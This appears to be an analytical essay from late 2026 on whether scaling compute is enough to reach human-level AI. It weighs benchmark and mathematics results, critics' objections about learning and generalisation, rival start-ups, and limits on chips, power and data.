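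During that period, Epoch audited the test's problems after OpenAI found more errors than expected. It corrected 12 and removed 7, leaving 43. These changes explain only a small part of the rise. At launch, all the models together had solved three problems. Even if they had also been right about all 12 that Epoch later corrected, they would have solved 15 of 43, or 35%.

In June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of the ten research-level problems in the second round of a test called First Proof, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). Somebody already knew the answers to those problems, so open problems are a harder test. On 6 October, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63% and special cases for another 27%. For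 42%, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it fully solved around 6% of them. It is harder to say how much people steered the work, because OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

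Six weeks later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four machine checks, one with an independently written checker, and the proof had passed them all by the next day.

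Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge had been trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting. He guided the project to the right counterpart of that setting in the full problem, after which Claude increasingly took over and "far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result that the project built on, to 16 November. Claude therefore did not solve the problem unaided, because an expert chose the direction and another company's AI research supplied a starting point, but it contributed too much of the hardest mathematics to be called an assistant.

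Tao had complained earlier in the year that such announcements are poor evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, repeat the point that "Successes are announced and failures are not", and add that outsiders seldom know what a result cost or how much mathematicians guided it. They therefore gave five models the same 68 open problems, with $300 for each problem and no human help. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Astra solved two, or 3%, and the others solved none.

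Bloom chose those problems from a list of 652 for their interest and difficulty, so the 3% success rate does not apply to open problems in general. The 3% is also weak evidence of a ceiling, since scores on Tier 4 started at about 5%. The Riemann proof also answers part of Tao's complaint. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that one could previously suspect AI of solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, and a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

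I would not rely on the claim that no task has shown a "lasting" ceiling. Anyone can call a low score temporary, so the claim is almost impossible to refute until years later. The evidence also comes largely from tasks where a computer can check the answer, and these are the easiest to train on with reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test", which includes a great deal of science and software but excludes much of what people do at work.

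### How large the remaining gap is

GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3, and Patel's Believer attributes this to only about a hundredfold increase in scale. The world could afford to scale GPT-4 up another 10,000 times before the cost reached 1% of global output. The Skeptic replies that the text for such a model doesn't exist, and that developers would need 100,000 times more data than they seemed to have. When Patel asked Dario Amodei about the data problem in 2023, Amodei answered, "My guess is that this will not be a blocker", because there were many sources of data and many ways to generate more.

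Even if Amodei is right, scaling could still fail if today's methods learn too little from their data. The Skeptic notes that GPT-4 was trained on the equivalent of 20,000 years of human reading, yet could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer without being able to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A method that learns this inefficiently might not improve with any amount of further data.

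The Believer replies with an argument from biology. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size. Chimpanzees have mental gaps too, and a brain about three times as large, with some adjustments, was enough to close them. This is a good argument that scaling up can sometimes produce a very large jump in ability, but it doesn't show where today's models stand. Patel adds that rodent brains scale much worse than primate brains, and nobody knows which of the two a language model resembles.

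Tests of ordinary work suggest that AI is still some distance from human level. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its capabilities index. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A failed test does not measure how far a model has to go, and the next model may pass. But average scores could make the gap look smaller than it is. In a model by the economist Joshua Gans, which Econlib describes, scaling steadily raises the average quality of an AI system's answers, but confident errors persist in places that users can't predict.

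Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware together would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right.

### Testing the word "alone"

Few people who build or study AI systems credit compute with all of the progress. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", but says algorithms and data are also important. OpenAI attributes Astra to "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". The question is how much of the progress each factor explains.

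Researchers usually measure a better algorithm by the compute it saves. If a new method reaches the same loss as an old one with half the compute, they count it as equivalent to doubling the compute. Ho and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Even so, they found that growth in compute had contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms had.

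Gundlach and colleagues (2025) then found that much of the algorithmic gain appears only at scale. When they tested individual improvements on small models, the savings fell far short of the earlier estimate. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with compute.

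Suppose, for example, that two methods start with the same error, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the old method's error by 10% and the new one's by 15%. After one tenfold increase, the old method would need about 3.5 times as much compute to match the new one, and after four it would need about 150 times as much. A researcher who tested the new method only on small models would think it a modest improvement.

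It is hard to divide the credit for this progress between compute and ideas. The transformer would have been much less useful without the growth in compute, and the same compute would have achieved much less with an LSTM. Critics who credit ideas and defenders who credit compute can therefore cite the same gain. But somebody had to invent the transformer, so the record doesn't show that compute would have been enough without new ideas.

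Prices show a similar trend. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004 a question. The cost falls fastest when a score has just been reached, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years, perhaps because developers can briefly charge extra for an ability that nobody else sells.

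Roodman and Bye estimate that this decline is six times as fast as the decline in the price of compute, so cheaper chips can't account for most of it. Better algorithms and competition between developers presumably explain much of the rest. The exact rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold a year on one mathematics competition to a thousandfold at some levels of performance.

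Customers' bills have not necessarily fallen. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the price of AI of a given quality roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, however, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price of a token dropped. These findings are compatible with a 13-fold fall because Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu tracked the market as a whole. Cheaper scores matter for the scaling argument because a fixed budget now pays for many more attempts at a problem. They are not evidence that models will gain the next ability, since the price of reaching a score can fall only after some model has reached it.

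This evidence gives little support to the narrow reading, that larger pretraining runs are enough. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning contributed to the recent results in mathematics, and nobody has shown that pretraining alone would have produced them. The broad reading has much stronger support, provided that it allows for steady improvement in algorithms. For problems with checkable answers, more compute of every kind and refinements of today's methods have overcome obstacles that experts expected to last for years or decades.

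The same evidence doesn't establish the broad reading for work without a clear test of success, or for learning that continues after training. It supports the indirect reading only by analogy. Claude supplied original ideas for a proof that mathematicians had sought for more than 150 years, which makes it easier to believe that such systems could supply missing ideas in AI research. But a computer can check a proof in a day, while testing a new learning method may require a large and expensive training run.

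## The argument that something is missing

Many AI researchers have doubted that scaling would be enough. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published its Presidential Panel's report on the future of AI research. The panel had surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, and 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

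People still cite this figure, but it reflects earlier opinion. The respondents answered before any AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and long before Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The wording is also ambiguous, so someone who rejected only the narrow reading, that larger pretraining runs are enough, could have given the same answer as someone who rejected the broad one.

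The reasons for doubting scaling have held up better than the number. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling". Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes his view that the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He wrote on X in November 2025 that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important will continue to be missing". Critics disagree about what is missing. Their main candidates are sample efficiency, continual learning, world models (often together with physical skill) and reliable generalisation to new problems.

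### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each example or hour of experience. Transformer illustrates the gap between people and AI with driving lessons. Florida requires teenagers to log 50 supervised hours before they can get a licence, while Waymo's driving model has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours comes to 1,500 miles, so the model has had over 100,000 times as much practice on real roads alone. No plausible correction would remove a difference that large, although the comparison is a little unfair. Waymo's total keeps rising whether or not the extra miles teach the model anything, and a 16-year-old has already spent 16 years watching how things move.

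Richard Sutton thinks language models learn from the wrong source. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a model trained to imitate text learns what a person would say, whereas an animal acts, sees what happens and learns from the result. He agreed that language models use huge amounts of compute, as his bitter lesson recommends. But they also rely on huge amounts of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually. Language models would then be another example of the reliance on human knowledge that the lesson warns against.

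This forecast was about a competing kind of system that did not exist yet. By December 2026 the strongest general systems were still language models. Reinforcement learning had brought them somewhat closer to what Sutton wants, but most of their knowledge still came from human text.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving research, told Patel in October 2025 that this kind of reinforcement learning is very wasteful. A model may write thousands of words of reasoning and receive a single score at the end. If the answer is right, the algorithm reinforces every step that led to it, including wrong turns, whereas a person would look back and work out which steps had helped.

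Whether AI has closed this gap depends on when one starts counting experience. If counting starts after training, the test is whether a model can learn an unfamiliar task with no more experience than an adult needs. The ARC-AGI-3 games measure this by counting moves. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level. GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's own memory features, needed 51.7% fewer moves per level on average than this human baseline. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. The objection that trained models need more experience than people to learn a new task no longer holds for small worlds with fixed rules.

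A stricter test counts all the data a model has ever seen. The gap between models and people is still vast on this test, since GPT-4 needed the equivalent of 20,000 years of reading. Some researchers are trying to reduce the amount of data needed. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that learned from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only about a thousand puzzles. It beat many large language models on the first ARC test but scored only 7% on the second. So today's network designs can learn a fair amount from little data, but much less than a person would.

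The stricter test may not matter much for human-level AI, since an employer cares how quickly a new worker learns the job, not how much the worker read beforehand. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, also doubts that people are better at learning in general. He suggested to Transformer that they may only be better at learning what matters in human life, because of biases they are born with. Training that needs a lot of data does become an obstacle where data is scarce, as it is for many kinds of physical and professional work.

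### Continual learning

A person who starts a new job is usually much better at it after six months, but a language model with frozen weights begins every session with the abilities it had when training ended. Continual learning would let the model improve with experience too. In the same interview, Karpathy listed the lack of it among the main faults of current models, complaining that you can't just tell a model something and expect it to remember. He compared the missing step to sleep, when people seem to turn the day's experience into long-term memory.

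A fair test would put an agent in one job for several months and check whether it improved as much as a new employee does, by whatever mechanism. The available evidence covers only hours. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, built on an open Chinese model, that played the ARC-AGI-3 games for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tested guesses about each game's rules in short bursts of moves, then saved the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files it could consult after its context window filled up. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, even though its weights were not updated on the test games.

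How much information a model can carry forward greatly affects its score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which keeps only the model's own notes, and 100% with OpenAI's harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5% in the same way.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, drew a sceptical conclusion from the first such result, for GPT-6 Astra. The title overstates the harness's role. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without OpenAI's harness. The better model therefore added about 55 points and the better harness another 37. But Constantin has a point about the 37 points, because a system that loses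 a third of its score when it has to write its own notes isn't good at deciding what to remember.

Files can replace some kinds of memory better than others. The rules of a puzzle game are easy to write down, and so are most facts about a company. It is much harder to write down how to judge which customer complaints are serious, or how hard to grip a wet plate. Nobody knows how much ordinary work depends on knowledge that is hard to write down, so the objection still applies to long jobs, though it is weaker than it was in 2025.

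Karpathy has become more impressed by what agents can do without memory. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents had gone from mostly failing to mostly working within a few months. He had not changed his mind about memory, but fewer useful tasks seemed to require it.

### World models and physical skill

A world model is an internal model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. Someone with a good world model can think through a plan before trying it. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known advocate of building AI around world models. According to Transformer, before leaving Meta in 2025 he said that making language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI.

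LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A language model predicts the next token exactly, and a video generator predicts every pixel. A JEPA system first compresses its input into a more abstract description, then predicts how that description will change. In a film of a car passing a tree, it could track the car and ignore the movement of each leaf. Meta's V-JEPA 2 used this approach to guide a robot in moving objects it had never seen.

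The claim that language models have no world model at all was already doubtful in 2022. Transformer recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The network nevertheless developed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves. A later experiment, however, suggests that a network can predict well without an accurate model of the world. A network learned to give nearly flawless driving directions in New York, but the map researchers recovered from it was full of impossible streets.

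GPT-6 Astra's performance in games is stronger evidence. ARC Prize found that the model described each game in its own compact notation, recording where things were, how they interacted and which moves should follow. In one test, where it could also write and run code, it had to get through a maze patrolled by guards. It wrote a program to find routes, others for combat and the guards' movements, and another to compare its predictions with what had happened on screen. Astra had built a full world model from scratch during play.

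Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of pure deep learning, had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the result "extraordinarily vindicating" because Astra does in effect what he had recommended. Defenders of scaling can also cite the result as support, since no engineer had to write those symbols into the program. Marcus adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works, and that the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects it to do best where a computer can check the answer.

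Robots are a better test of LeCun's position than grids with fixed rules, because symbols describe such grids much better than they describe a pile of wet laundry. To close this part of the gap, a general model would have to do ordinary household jobs in an unfamiliar home about as reliably and quickly as a person.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test of this kind in simulation. Each language model controlled a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. It practised each of ten tasks five times, and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

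The results varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in the navigation episodes. But in 90 attempts between them, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack and no laundry into the washing machine.

Performance in tests on real robots is similarly weak but improving very fast. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), covers tests by the robotics company XDOF of a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 19.6%, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

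Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two language models above every system designed for robots. But the top-ranked model completes only about one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test, and each success takes about half an hour and costs about $115. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it has some interest in the subject seeming urgent, but these figures are unflattering to the models.

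It is less clear why the models improved. Playground found that skill at controlling robots used to correlate with skill at coding, but that GPT-6.2 Astra is far better with robots than its coding scores predict. Playground suspects that developers have begun to train their models specifically for robot use. If so, the gains come from applying today's methods to a neglected skill. That fits the broad reading of "scaling alone", but a larger pretraining run would not have produced the gains by itself. In earlier tests by Anthropic, language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, and did much better when they supervised a separate controller trained for movement.

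Dedicated robot systems have also surprised sceptics. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews the designer of a set of household challenges for humanoids, who had assumed that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch. Robots with only cameras learned to do both. "You just throw more video demonstrations at it, and it works", he concluded, a view close to the scaling hypothesis.

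How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. Demis Hassabis's definition includes an athlete's physical skill, so tasks like loading a dishwasher count. Hendrycks and colleagues test ten cognitive abilities, and an AI could match a well-educated adult on all of them without being able to fold a shirt.

### Reliable generalisation to new problems

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests and co-founded ARC Prize, has long argued that AI researchers confuse skill with intelligence. A system can acquire almost any skill if its makers supply enough practice, so a high score may only reflect how much practice it had. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. So his tests use problems that nobody can prepare for by memorising and that need only basic concepts such as objects, counting and shapes.

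ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver works out a rule from a few before-and-after examples and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 uses harder puzzles of the same type, and ARC-AGI-3 replaces them with games. The scores for GPT-6.2 come from ARC Prize's results page, except the 70.3%, which Faisal reports. The 0.43% comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

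| Test | Released | An earlier score | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (winner of the 2025 competition) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, 2026) | 100% with OpenAI's harness, 70.3% with the standard one |

AI systems took about five years to score well on the first ARC test, about 16 months on the second and six months on the third. Objections that relied on low ARC scores no longer hold. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a chart of GPT models' results on ARC-AGI-2 "would mostly just be a flat line". That was a reasonable description at the time, but it did not predict the rise in scores that followed.

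Chollet (2025) said in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". The later scores don't refute this, because the models that earned them also used reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he expected the field to turn to systems that adapt to new problems as they encounter them, and GPT-6 Astra is arguably such a system. But according to Pixel Magazine, he said in September 2026 that progress had been twice as fast as he predicted, and he now expected AGI sooner.

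ARC Prize doesn't consider the matter settled. It believes an AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, where the best score so far is Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2%. It is also preparing a fourth test for early 2027, on tasks that require new ideas instead of new combinations of known ones. ARC Prize said when it launched the games that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so critics will be unfair when they accuse it of moving the goalposts.

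Sutskever worries instead that models do brilliantly on tests and then fail at simple things. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he described a coding agent that fixes one bug by introducing another, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He compared today's models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who practised for 100 hours and did nearly as well would probably have the better career. He thinks models generalise far worse than people do.

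*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of failure. The Google team wrote short questions that almost anyone can understand, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of several leading models got it wrong and at least three out of four people got it right. The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each containing four versions of one problem that differ in details such as names, order or layout.

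On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The team then applied a much stricter test, which required a model to answer all four versions of a problem correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The top five averaged 86% on this test. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter test.

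These results are less bad for AI than they look. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' score on a single try. Kelly and colleagues did not ask anyone to answer 16 times in a row, and people might do badly if they got bored. The team also chose questions that leading models had already gotten wrong, so the test is a poor estimate of how often models fail in general.

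Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or miscounted objects. People found the visual questions easiest. Longer reasoning hardly helped the models with these questions. Turning Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning down from high to low reduced its consistency score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones. A model that misreads a picture at the start can still be wrong however long it reasons. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can answer reliably, also found consistent weaknesses.

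Still, this doesn't look like a permanent barrier. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% for consistency on the visual questions, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than eleven weeks later, scored 90.2%. Most failures also don't suggest that a model lacks the ability altogether. When one of the top 12 models made an error in a family of four versions, it usually answered the other three correctly every time.

A smaller class of errors fits the critics' account better. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed the detail the researchers had changed, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition was different. A system that relies too heavily on what it has seen before would be expected to make such errors. But three out of four human raters made the same kind of error, naming a real treaty when asked about an event that had never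 happened.

The claim that models cannot solve new kinds of problems has proved false, at least for puzzles and games, but models are still less dependable than their best results suggest. This matters a lot to anyone who wants to hand over a whole job, because errors accumulate over a long task.

### Does scaling fail in principle?

The objections so far depend on what models can do at a given date, so a new model can overturn them. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, makes an argument that would hold however good the models became:

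1. To become generally intelligent, a system must be able to change its own structure to suit a problem, including its number of parameters and the arrangement of its layers.
2. Scaling produces a larger network whose structure is still fixed.
3. Scaling alone therefore cannot produce general intelligence.

Kriuk gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter transformer given a problem better suited to a decision tree, which is a simple chain of yes-or-no questions. The transformer does not turn into a decision tree, so it succeeds or fails with the architecture it already has.

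The second premise is true of today's models, but the example does little to support the first. A language model that needs a decision tree can write one as a program and run it, much as GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to get through a maze. Similarly, a laptop can run both a spreadsheet and a chess game without rearranging its circuits. Whether an AI is human-level depends on which tasks it can do, so to support the first premise, Kriuk would need to identify a task that people can do and that a fixed network with tools cannot.

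A stronger argument is that human brains change physically as people learn, whereas a model with frozen weights can use only what it absorbed in training and what it can read from its context and files. But files can grow without limit, and a network that can read, write and run programs has no obvious ceiling on what it can compute. It might still be extremely slow or clumsy at some things. Only experiments can determine whether this would keep AI below human level, which is the same question that continual learning raises.

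Kriuk also points out that people still choose a model's design, training data and rewards, and that building a frontier model takes far more people than building a narrow one did a decade ago. This is a good objection to the word "alone", but the human work needed to build a model does not limit what the finished model can do.

### Companies betting on other methods

Several critics of scaling have raised large sums to build something else. The figures come from Transformer.

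| Company | Leading figure | Method | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models that predict abstract states | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | World models | $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion |
| Odyssey | Oliver Cameron | World models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

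Silver led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind and worked on AlphaZero, which taught itself chess without studying human games. He hopes to do the same for intelligence in general, which makes his company, Ineffable, the most direct test of Sutton's view. This is difficult because most of life lacks the clear rules and clear winner that chess has. Ineffable had no product when Transformer described it.

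Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, believes language models can't invent anything truly new. He compares them to a net that always has small holes, however tightly it is woven. His company's early demonstration was a strong, light, flexible sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing. When two journalists from Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something they thought looked similar. The Riemann proof, to which Claude contributed much of the hardest mathematics, makes Cao's claim even harder to defend.

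Large AI companies are hedging too. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs, and Hassabis has said there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. This is evidence that well-informed people take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show that anything is missing, since a company with billions to spend would sensibly fund other approaches even if it thought scaling was fairly unlikely to fail.

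Most of these start-ups don't reject scale either. Cameron told *Transformer* that current world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", which would need far more data to make the jump that GPT-3 made. The most useful data would be first-person video of people doing everyday things, but the internet has much less of that than of text. Some companies now pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do the laundry.

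## Whether compute, data, power and money can keep growing

Even if scaling would be enough to reach human-level AI, developers could run out of chips, electricity, text or money first. *From AGI to ASI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests that the central question for getting from human-level AI to superintelligence may be "whether scaling can be sustained long enough". Once a system can do what a person can, more compute would let its owner run millions of copies at higher speed, and it is hard to argue that such a workforce would not be superhuman. This reasoning doesn't apply to the earlier step of reaching human-level AI, because running more copies of a system that cannot learn on the job would not give it that ability. For that step, it matters both whether scaling would be enough and whether it can continue.

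The same researchers split the past decade's growth in "effective compute", roughly tenfold a year, into three factors that multiply together: computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. If spending stopped growing, the other two would still give about 4.5-fold growth a year, so running short of money would slow progress but not stop it.

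### The 2024 forecast

Most public estimates of these limits come from one research group. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each possible constraint would allow:

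| Constraint | Largest feasible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with training spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the time signals take to pass through the network and between chips. A training run must process many batches of data one after another, so latency would keep a large enough run from finishing in time, however many chips it had. That limit is far off, and Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first, followed by chips.

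Growth has kept up with the forecast so far. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run Epoch AI could identify in mid-2026 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP requires a 400-fold increase, which would take a little over four years even at the slower rate of fourfold a year. The recent trend is less certain because developers have disclosed little about the size of their runs since early 2025.

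### Chips

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. It assumed one company could get about a fifth of the supply, so the total supply would have to be about 100 million.

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The world's stock tripled that year, so about 13 million of those were sold in 2025. Annual sales, measured in computing power, have been growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, chipmakers will sell about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 83 million in 2027, and the total will pass 100 million about three years earlier than the forecast requires.

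But a supply that grows 2.5-fold a year cannot indefinitely support training runs that grow fivefold a year. Developers have made up the difference partly by training for longer. Runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that they could last a full year by around 2029, with a range of 2026 to 2036. Few developers would want to train for longer than that, because better methods would appear before the model was finished.

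The leading developers have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and increase theirs a third faster than the total grows. They reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Growth in frontier training compute would therefore probably slow around the end of the decade, even if chip factories kept expanding at today's pace.

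### Electricity

Electricity has been less of an obstacle than Epoch AI expected. In 2024, it thought single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) were likely by 2030. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 GW by mid-2026. OpenAI's total capacity grew from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 1.9 GW in 2025, and it expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI's 2024 allowance of about 30 GW for all AI data centres in the United States in 2030 now looks too low.

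Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, judged that electricity was unlikely to limit training before 2028. After that, delays in building and connecting new power supplies would be a bigger problem than cost. A new American transmission line takes about ten years, and new power plants have recently taken an average of five years to connect to the grid. Developers can avoid some of these delays by building gas or solar plants beside their data centres, which takes under two years. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that even if developers paid for all the power plants themselves, power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips in 2030.

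In China, chips are scarcer than electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes the country's huge expansion of power generation as a way to narrow the gap with the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much compute a large site can provide without good chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then uses Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips it contains. The resulting estimate is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

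The 7% implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's trends page listed 1.5 million in the same month, which would reduce Horinger's share of Colossus 2's capacity to about 5%. Huawei also pays more per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $50,000 at New Carlisle.

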